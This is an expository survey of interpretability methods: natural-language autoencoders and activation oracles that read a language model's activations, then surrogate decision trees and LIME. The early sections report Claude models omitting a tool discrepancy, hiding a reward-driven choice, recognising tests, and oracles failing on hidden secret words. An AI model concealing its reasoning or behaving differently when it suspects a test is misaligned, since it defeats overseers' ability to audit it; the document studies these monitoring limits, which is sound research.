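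In another case, the researchers' interpretation of the explanations went further than their check on it. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph, which traces the influence of features on an output, confirmed that an earlier result ending in 91 had outweighed the tool's 492. The graph establishes where the answer came from, but the conclusion about deception still depends on the NLA.

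The reconstructor allows a more direct test, because researchers can edit an explanation and turn it back into an activation. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt (background instructions) had indicated a reward for even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, a technique called steering.

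The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random vector was added. The explanation had therefore captured something that influenced the choice. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, however, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The same kind of edit changed the planned rhyme in a couplet about half the time.

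### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic has mainly used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, and it may not mention its suspicion. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning contained no doubts about whether the situation was real, but the NLA explanations described the scenario as constructed.

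No one can observe what the model believed, so the team changed the situation and checked whether the readings changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if a language model found evaluation awareness in the explanation of any of those tokens. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

The team first compared tests with ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The team also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or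 stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Evaluation awareness would produce both results, but they could also arise if the explanations were describing the text. Exam questions have recognizable features, and rewriting the questions removes them. The researchers designed the grading to exclude explanations that only described a task's format, but this was difficult, and some explanations of coding tests named the benchmark.

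Steering provides a check that does not depend on the prompt's wording. The team took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference increased measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it reduced it. However, they added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the experiment shows that the verbalizer can report this kind of signal when researchers insert it, but not that it correctly reports the model's own suspicions.

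The measure also can't be read as a probability. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of responses in which the model said it suspected a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### How often the accounts are wrong

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, or fluent but false statements. To measure them, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages of text. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims that could be checked against each passage and judge whether they were true. Haiku made some mistakes, but the team considered it generally reliable.

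More specific claims were much less accurate. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those naming a person or other entity and 24% of those giving a detail such as a quotation. Most false claims were still related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors are harder to notice than random ones because they seem reasonable to a reader who knows the subject.

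The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose and the explanations became better at revealing facts such as a user's occupation. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the share of plausible claims from the normally started NLA fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to verify individual claims. The team tested both patterns only on claims about the input text. They have no comparable measurements for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims an auditor most wants to check.

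### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Someone monitoring a model with an NLA needs to tell a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï distinguishes this ability, called discrimination, from identification, which is matching an account to the right activation. The invented code about boats and dentists allows perfect identification because each phrase belongs to exactly one activation, but none of the phrases is true.

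Denamganaï's draft, dated October 2026, tests both abilities on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test runs a candidate account c through the reconstructor and scores it by

cos(AR(c), h)

which is 1 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the real activation h. The verbalizer's own explanation served as the true account. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared it with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

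Denamganaï then had a language model write rivals that each changed a single claim. For example, one explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and its rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright". A second language model checked that each rival's meaning had changed. The original explanation beat these rivals 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

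The geometry explains why. On average, the reconstruction of a true account is already 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If the two were exactly perpendicular, the new error would follow from

cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ cos 22.06°

so the error would grow by only about 0.06 degrees. This is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, and another conversation's account increased it by 23.86. The score was therefore much more sensitive to a change of wording than to a change of fact.

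This helps explain why training does not reduce confabulation. A verbalizer that writes "copyright" in place of "trademark" receives almost the same reward, so there is little pressure to correct the error, though there may be some. When Denamganaï swapped single words without ensuring that the claim became false, the true account won between 48% and 51% of comparisons, slightly less often than against the rivals. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, and the size of the difference is very uncertain.

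The experiment covers one NLA for one small model, with few conversations and only one position in each. All the false claims were about the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the NLA discriminates between claims about a model's plans or intentions. It also assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. Given how often NLAs confabulate, some of the original claims must have been false before they were altered, and there is no reason to expect one false claim to do better than another. Some of the failures may therefore come from the test's design.

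Denamganaï argues that the test favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a human monitor never sees. But a different way of reading the reconstructor's output might do better than the cosine. In a separate test of telling original explanations from reworded ones, a small trained classifier scored 0.903 and the cosine scored 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. The output therefore contains information that the cosine does not capture, although Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the false rivals.

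### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation instead of producing a general description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In others, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations.

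The oracle's prompt contains a question and one or more placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v from the target network to the oracle's own activation r:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ × v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as r, so that the oracle can handle activations from different sources.

Direct questions are convenient if the researcher knows what to look for, but in the Russian case, nobody had thought to ask about the user's native language. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can produce a reasonable answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles from NLA verbalizers and found that scores shifted by around 10% when they reworded the questions. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing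 electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that their oracles often answer with little basis. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested whether a measure of confidence could identify the wrong answers. They used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and asked four oracles to name the word. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 questions for each oracle and method.

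The researchers measured the oracle's confidence in several ways. They asked it for a number from 0 to 100. They also asked the same question 20 times and counted how often the most common answer appeared. In another test, they gave the oracle the list of 20 words and calculated the probability it assigned to each. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the measure is useless.

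| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, from list | Separation, stated number | Separation, agreement over 20 answers | Separation, from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' written confidence scores did not help identify which answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was a much better guide, and giving the oracles a list of possible answers worked best. The list also made them more accurate, because in free answers they often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password". However, an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list and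 would have to rely on repeated answers or on the probability of the answer.

Repetition can't reveal an omission that an oracle makes consistently. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding one of five words. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" became worse, not better, at finding that word. In the clearest comparison, oracles trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

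A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each had trouble with their own word but could still find the other. One likely reason is that the hidden word was present throughout training but never in the answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment used only one underlying model.

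An NLA could develop a similar blind spot. If part of the activation is the same on every input, the reconstructor can learn to supply it without a description, so the verbalizer doesn't improve the reconstruction by describing it. A persistent hidden goal might be constant in this way.

### Do the accounts contain anything that isn't in the text?

An accurate explanation adds nothing if a person could have written it after reading the conversation. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2025. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the concern is that a model may recover the input text from the activations and then answer from that text. Denamganaï reports that the same work also found that existing benchmarks could be solved from the conversation alone, and that the describing models often drew on their own knowledge instead of the target network's.

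Li and colleagues' test, PersonaQA, uses facts that neither the prompt nor the describing model contains. They trained a target network on biographies of fictional people, then gave it a prompt containing only a person's name. The describing model had to answer questions about that person from the target network's activations. The describing models they tested did slightly better than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

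Karvonen and colleagues built their own version because the original data was not public. Theirs had 100 people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference there. The low scores may partly reflect how the target networks stored the facts. The networks themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

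The secret-word experiments give clearer evidence. The prompts did not contain the word, so an oracle without access to the activations could be right at most 5% of the time. All four oracles did much better, so they were getting information from the activations that was not in the text. But the same oracles sometimes just copied a word from the prompt or the question, so not every answer contains such information.

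The position of NLAs is less certain. In Anthropic's tests on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude, the explanations sometimes named a hidden motive that was not in the prompt. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that same model, so the explanations could have drawn on information about the motive already in the verbalizer. Denamganaï also cites work by Audrey Anurin, who found that one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbalizer, with some loss of accuracy. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt.

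Denamganaï proposes a test that would separate the two sources. Researchers would keep the conversation the same, steer the model into two different internal states, and then ask which account belongs to which state. Anyone who had only the conversation could only guess, so an NLA that did better than guessing would have to be using the activation.

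## Decision trees extracted from trained networks

A decision tree produces predictions directly, so researchers can run it on the same inputs as the network and count how often the two agree. With a written summary, a person or another model must first turn the words into predictions. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an influential method for extracting trees. TREPAN builds a global surrogate for a classifier from the network's outputs alone, so it works regardless of the network's internal structure.

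### How TREPAN grows a tree

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm learns from examples labeled with correct answers. TREPAN replaces those answers with the network's outputs, including its mistakes, because the tree has to imitate the network rather than solve the task.

The tree starts as a single node. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a node n to split, choosing the one with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

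Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Multiplying reach by one minus fidelity gives the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04, so it comes before a node that receives 5% and agrees on only half, which scores 0.025.

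Training examples run out towards the bottom of a tree. In 1,000 applications to the lender from the first section, about 20 are flagged, and a is true in about ten of those. An ordinary algorithm would have to choose its next split from those ten cases. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases at every split, so it would generate another 990 flagged applications in which a is true and run the network on them. It draws each entry in an application separately from the values in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node. This can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

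To choose a split, TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the network's outputs, then tries adding conditions to it. The result can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "2 of {a, not b, c}", which is true when at least two of the three conditions hold. A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN estimates with confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same output from the network. Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 splits.

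On the loan network, the 95% rule would end the process after one split, giving the same one-split tree as in the first section. After the best first split, at least 98% of the applications on each side have the same decision, so both sides become leaves. This would happen even though TREPAN can generate as many flagged applications as necessary. A threshold of 99.5% would make the process continue.

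Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, using networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree from the training data without a network.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 splits | TREPAN splits |
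|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that TREPAN can use the network to label unlimited extra examples, while C4.5 has only the training set. TREPAN's trees also had fewer splits, but an m-of-n split is harder to read than a split with one condition. The tree for protein-coding DNA had ten splits, which contained 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by these counts and did not test the trees on readers.

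### Extraction in 2017

Two decades later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved the sampling. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserved some of the relationships between inputs and let them sample directly from the region that leads to a given node. An earlier method, born-again trees, drew samples from the whole distribution and discarded those that missed the node, which left very few for the deeper splits.

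Their algorithm chooses the split with the largest gain:

gain = H(node) − H(left branch) − H(right branch)

*H* at a point in the tree is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by (1 minus the sum of the squared proportions of each output there). It is zero when all the inputs that reach that point get the same output. At the top of the loan tree, splitting on *a* has a gain of about 0.48, and splitting on *c* has a gain of zero.

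Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree this procedure would grow from unlimited data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either tree matches the network. For example, a one-split tree for the loan network would omit the flag no matter how many samples it was grown from.

They compared their trees with those of CART, another standard algorithm, on several small datasets. The table gives their results for neural networks. The first three rows use F1, where higher is better, and the last two use the average squared difference from the network's output, where lower is better.

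| Data | Cases | CART | Bastani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | 2.59 | 2.37 |
| Student grades | 382 | 5.10 | 4.27 |

The new trees did better in every comparison, mostly by modest margins. Bastani and colleagues wrote that a tree that approximates the model well mirrors its computation, but the two loan networks in the first section show that a good approximation can't establish this.

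In 2017, Frosst and Hinton built a soft decision tree for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. An ordinary node sends each image down one branch, but a soft node multiplies the pixels by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability of going right, so every image reaches every leaf with some probability. As Lal and Mithal (2022) explain in *NN2Rules*, this means researchers can train the tree in the same way as a network. Frosst and Hinton trained theirs to reproduce a network's outputs. However, the reader has to interpret a grid of weights at each node instead of a question about one input.

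These methods are now mainly of historical interest. Most worked on tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, where a question such as "is the patient over 60?" is a natural way to split the data. A question about the 40th token of a language model's input would seldom explain anything.

### The size of an exact tree

Lal and Mithal extracted rules that match a network exactly, which is one extreme of the trade-off between size and fidelity. Their networks had only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next, and their inputs were all categories, such as age group. The table shows how many rules it took to describe every input that a network classified as positive. It also shows a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

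| Data | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

For the income data, the last 0.8% of fidelity required more than 12,000 extra rules. Listing every distinct positive case in the training data would have taken only 1,793 rules, although that list would not cover any other cases. Some of the excess comes from the method, which considers the inputs in a fixed order and so splits single rules into several, so a shorter exact list may exist.

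Another exact method uses the structure of the network. Each neuron in the loan network applies the function max(0, x), called a ReLU. The neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Which neurons are on determines the formula for the score. If only h₁ is on, the score is a − c − 0.5. If only h₂ is on, it is b + c − 1.5, and if neither is on, it is −0.5. An exact tree can therefore test whether a − c is above zero, then whether b + c − 1 is above zero, and apply the matching formula at each leaf.

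Each extra neuron can double the number of on-off patterns, so two neurons have up to four patterns and 20 have up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Many of these may be impossible. In the loan network, h₁ and h₂ are never on together. A single layer of 20 ReLUs with three numerical inputs can produce at most 1,351 patterns. But the number still quickly becomes unmanageable in networks with many inputs and layers.

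Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this growth with an algorithm called RENTT, described in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. It runs the training data through the network, records which patterns occur and builds only the branches for those. In their tests, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. They estimate by extrapolation that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons. Most of the networks in their experiments on explanation had 12 hidden neurons, and the largest had 96.

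The resulting tree matches the network to within rounding error on inputs whose patterns occurred in the training data. An input with a new pattern requires a new branch. If the lender's training data contained no flagged applications, RENTT would build no branch for h₂, and the tree would have the same gap as the circuit traced on unflagged cases. The method covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It does not extend directly to transformers because attention multiplies activations together, so the result is no longer piecewise linear.

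An exact tree can also be as hard to read as the network. In the loan tree, the test "a − c > 0" is easy to understand, but with 50 inputs each test would compare a weighted sum of all 50 with a threshold. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is about as complex as the network and that, without further simplification, it is interpretable only in theory.

They therefore reduce the tree to a measure of how much each input matters. For a single case, they multiply each input by its weight in the formula at the relevant leaf. This is exact, but averaging over the whole tree loses information again. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x, which has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. The global "feature effect" is the average of the two slopes, which is zero, even though the output depends entirely on x. Their separate measure of contribution ignores signs, so it avoids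 this particular problem.

### Where a tree with high fidelity goes wrong

Engineers often want an explanation because a network has made a mistake, and mistakes are where a surrogate tends to be least reliable. Craven and Shavlik's results allow a rough check. With two classes, exactly one of the tree and the network is right whenever they disagree. The share of all cases in which the network is wrong and the tree disagrees with it is therefore

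½ × [(1 − fidelity) − (network accuracy − tree accuracy)]

For promoters, this is ½ × (14.3% − 3.0%), or about 5.7% of cases. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors, compared with about 90% of its correct answers. The same calculation puts the share of errors reproduced at 58% for protein-coding DNA, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease.

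Lal and Mithal measured how often an extracted tree agrees with its network when the network is wrong, using a simplified version of TREPAN that did not generate extra examples. On the car data, the tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of test cases but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong. The percentages imply only about 13 such cases, so the exact figure means little. Agreement was also lower on the network's errors in the other three datasets, falling from 94.9% to 85.5% for income, from 93.6% to 90.4% for contraception and from 98.4% to 87.5% for nursery admissions.

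The same model can also yield different trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model that predicted diabetes risk, then compared the nodes in corresponding positions. With 2,000 samples for each split, an average of 52% of the nodes had exactly the same test, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. Even then, about a third of the better method's tests depended on which random samples the algorithm had drawn. The measure is strict, since a split at age 50 and one at age 51 count as different. The model was a random forest rather than a neural network; a random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees by voting or averaging.

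Trees can also split on an input that the network ignores. Suppose the loan form has a fourth entry, d, which matches a on every past application. A tree that splits on d will agree with the network on those applications as often as a tree that splits on a. Someone reading the tree that splits on d would conclude that changing d could change the network's decision, but changing d has no effect. The only way to find out which tree matches the network is to run the network on applications where a and d differ. TREPAN generates such applications because it draws each entry separately, so its unrealistic samples are an advantage here.

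### Matching the network but missing its advantage

People sometimes use a surrogate to learn about the task as well as the network. They assume that an accurate imitation must capture what makes the network accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested this assumption with linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of the inputs. Using data on medical insurance costs, he trained a neural network, a linear surrogate to imitate it, and an ordinary linear model on the real costs.

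The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. On the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the ordinary linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, which is about as large as the network's 0.09 advantage in R² over the ordinary linear model.

Eshbaugh attributes this advantage to nonlinear patterns that the surrogate could not represent. That would explain why the surrogate fell to about the level of the ordinary linear model, but not why it fell 11 points below it. If the surrogate's departures from the network had been unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate's R² would have been about 0.79. The two must therefore have tended to shift predictions in the same direction, and Eshbaugh does not say why.

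This is a single result on one dataset, and TREPAN's trees showed the opposite pattern, outperforming trees trained on the real answers. It still proves that a surrogate can closely match an accurate network without being accurate itself. Eshbaugh also found that a surrogate for a house-price network matched the network about equally well in typical and high-income areas, but was less accurate than the network in typical areas and more accurate in high-income ones.

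### Readable features and essay scores

For text, researchers can replace tokens with features that people understand, such as sentence length. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for research models that grade school essays. They used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing prompts for 11- to 14-year-olds. Human graders had scored every response for Expression and for Conventions, which covers grammar, usage and mechanics. For each prompt and trait, the researchers trained a separate version of DeBERTa, a transformer from Microsoft, to predict the human score. No school used these models for grading.

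They then described each response with 61 features and tried four methods of reproducing DeBERTa's scores from them. Three methods condensed the features into a handful of broader measures, such as cohesion or vocabulary, and then fitted a linear model. The fourth, a random forest, used the features individually.

| Surrogate | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 |
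| Groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factors estimated from the data | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81–0.95 |

The forest did best on every model, even though its test was harder. It was tested on held-out responses, while the other methods were tested on the same responses used to fit them. The explanations that were easiest to read were the least faithful to DeBERTa's outputs.

The forest left between 5% and 19% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores unexplained. Its typical error was 44% of the standard deviation of those scores at an R² of 0.81, and 22% at 0.95. These errors may be concentrated in some essays. A forest that matched DeBERTa perfectly on 95% of essays and was off by a full standard deviation on the other 5% would also have an R² of 0.95. If pupils still learning English wrote most of that 5%, the overall R² would not show it.

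The remainder could reflect anything about an essay that the 61 features don't capture, such as whether a quotation supports the argument or whether a claim about the set text is true. The checks on grammar and punctuation were simple rules that would have missed many errors. Some of the remainder may also come from patterns in the 61 features that the forest failed to learn.

The forest is also probably not readable. It contained 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep, so it could have had up to 102,300 splits, compared with TREPAN's limit of 15. Bastani and colleagues had treated a random forest as the opaque model and extracted a tree to explain it. Hemenway and Wolfe also had to explain their forest. They used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, and averaged their sizes to rank the features. The ranking is therefore a summary of a surrogate, and each step can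 lose information.

The top feature for all six models was "cohesion strength", which combines vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", another leading feature, rises with the number of sentences up to five. A high ranking for either might mean that DeBERTa gives higher scores to well-connected writing, to longer answers, or to some other quality common in essays that are both. Researchers could test this by adding sentences that contribute nothing and checking whether DeBERTa's score changes.

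Hemenway and Wolfe matched the 15 most important features in the ranking to the grading criteria. For Expression, features that fitted the criteria made up 90% to 95% of the total importance, but for Conventions only 12% to 18%. DeBERTa may have been judging grammar partly by general signs of a good essay, but the study can't rule out that the grammar features were too crude or that the matching, which one researcher did by judgement, was incomplete.

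### Rudin's objection

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, even when they come with explanations. If a surrogate matched the network perfectly, people could use the surrogate and discard the network. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which. Rudin proposed instead training a model that people can understand from the start.

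This depends on whether such a model can be accurate enough. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the Rashomon effect as a reason for optimism. Many different models often predict almost equally well, so one of them may be simple. They quote Rudin and colleagues' remark that "understandable models have understandable flaws".

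On small tables of data, networks beat ordinary trees by between 3 and 13.5 percentage points in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, and by between 1.1 and 3.7 points in Lal and Mithal's. These comparisons may understate what simple models can do, because the ordinary trees came from algorithms that choose one split at a time. Vidal and Ferry review newer methods that search for the best tree as a whole, but these are harder to apply to large problems.

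The exact rules also weaken one step in Rudin's argument. The 12,802 rules for income match the network perfectly, but replacing the network with them would not make the decisions easier to understand. A perfect surrogate must also be short to be a usable replacement, and some networks may not have a short one.

A stronger reply is that a surrogate can help people find faults even if it is sometimes wrong. Bastani and colleagues used their tree to find a causal problem in the diabetes model, which a physician confirmed. Engineers can check any pattern they find in a tree by running the original model on suitable inputs, so an error in the tree takes up some of their time but need not lead to a false conclusion. A rejected loan applicant who is given a reason from the tree cannot check it this way. Rudin's objection is therefore much more serious when an institution uses a surrogate to justify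 individual decisions than when engineers use it to look for problems.

Hemenway and Wolfe take a similar position, measuring fidelity before interpreting any features and limiting their claims to the behaviour the forest reproduces. But they fitted their forests only to DeBERTa's scores, and Rudin's argument calls for a comparison with forests fitted to the human scores. DeBERTa's agreement with the human graders was between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If a forest trained on the human scores did as well, there would be little reason to use the transformer. If it did worse, the difference would show how much of DeBERTa's accuracy depends on something the 61 features miss.

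## Simple models fitted to part of a network's behaviour

A decision tree that covers a whole network is usually either very long or wrong about some inputs. A local surrogate imitates the network only near one input, so it can be short and still fit well. The best-known method for building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* "Model-agnostic" means that LIME, like TREPAN, needs only the network's outputs.

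### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes thousands of altered copies, removing a random selection of parts from each. A removed word disappears, and a removed patch turns grey. LIME runs the network on every copy and weights each copy by its closeness to the original:

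π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the original input x and the copy z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance 0 has a weight of 1, and a copy at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02.

Finally, LIME fits a small model g to the results. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, g is a weighted sum of the parts, and LIME looks for the weights that minimise

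Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the network's output for the copy, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each part still present and a 0 for each part removed. This is L + Ω from the first section, with no penalty for using up to K parts and an infinite penalty for using more. Checking every possible set of K parts would take too long, so LIME chooses them with a standard shortcut and then calculates their weights. Parts with positive weights favour the prediction, and parts with negative weights count against it.

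Suppose someone applies to the lender from the first section with entries a, b and c all true. The application is flagged, so the network approves it because b is true. LIME can make eight copies, from the unaltered application to one with every entry set to 0. If it uses each copy once and D² is the number of entries set to 0, the result depends on σ as shown below, where fidelity is R² over the weighted copies.

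| σ | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing *a* from this application would not change the decision, and the surrogate fitted to the narrowest neighbourhood reflects that. At σ = 3, *a* looks almost as important as *b*, because half of the copies have lost their flag and the network uses *a* to decide those. The surrogate averages two rules into one that the network never applies. Yao and colleagues use the term "phantom populations" for averages like this, which describe none of the groups they combine.

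The flag has a weight of 0 at every width, although it determines which of the other entries counts. Removing it helps an applicant who has only a and hurts one who has only b, and these effects cancel out. A weighted sum cannot express "b if flagged, otherwise a". More generally, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

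### The width of the neighbourhood

The same problem arises with a single numerical input. Suppose a network returns x³ and a researcher wants to know how much x matters at x = 0. The researcher samples evenly between −h and h and fits a straight line. The slope with the smallest squared error is

∫x⁴dx / ∫x²dx = (2h⁵/5) / (2h³/3) = 0.6h²

with both integrals running from −h to h. At h = 0.1 the slope is 0.006, and x looks irrelevant. At h = 2 the slope is 2.4, and x looks important. Both answers are reasonable, since the output never gets further from zero than 0.001 in the first neighbourhood but reaches 8 in the second. However, a reader who sees only the slope can't tell which neighbourhood it describes.

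Fidelity doesn't help the researcher choose between them. The line has an R² of 0.84 at every h, because changing h only rescales the same curve. In the loan example, fidelity was highest in the narrowest neighbourhood, but in other cases it may not favour any width. A variant called OptiLIME searches for the width that best combines fidelity and stability, where stability means getting a similar explanation each time the method runs. For x³, only stability would affect the choice.

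The purpose of the explanation is a better guide to how wide the neighbourhood should be. An applicant who can change one entry needs to know how the network responds to small changes in the current application. An engineer looking for unusual behaviour may want a wider neighbourhood, and would learn more by comparing several.

### Evidence that LIME finds real patterns

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words to classify any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words. The test shows that LIME works when a short, accurate explanation exists, but a large network may not have one.

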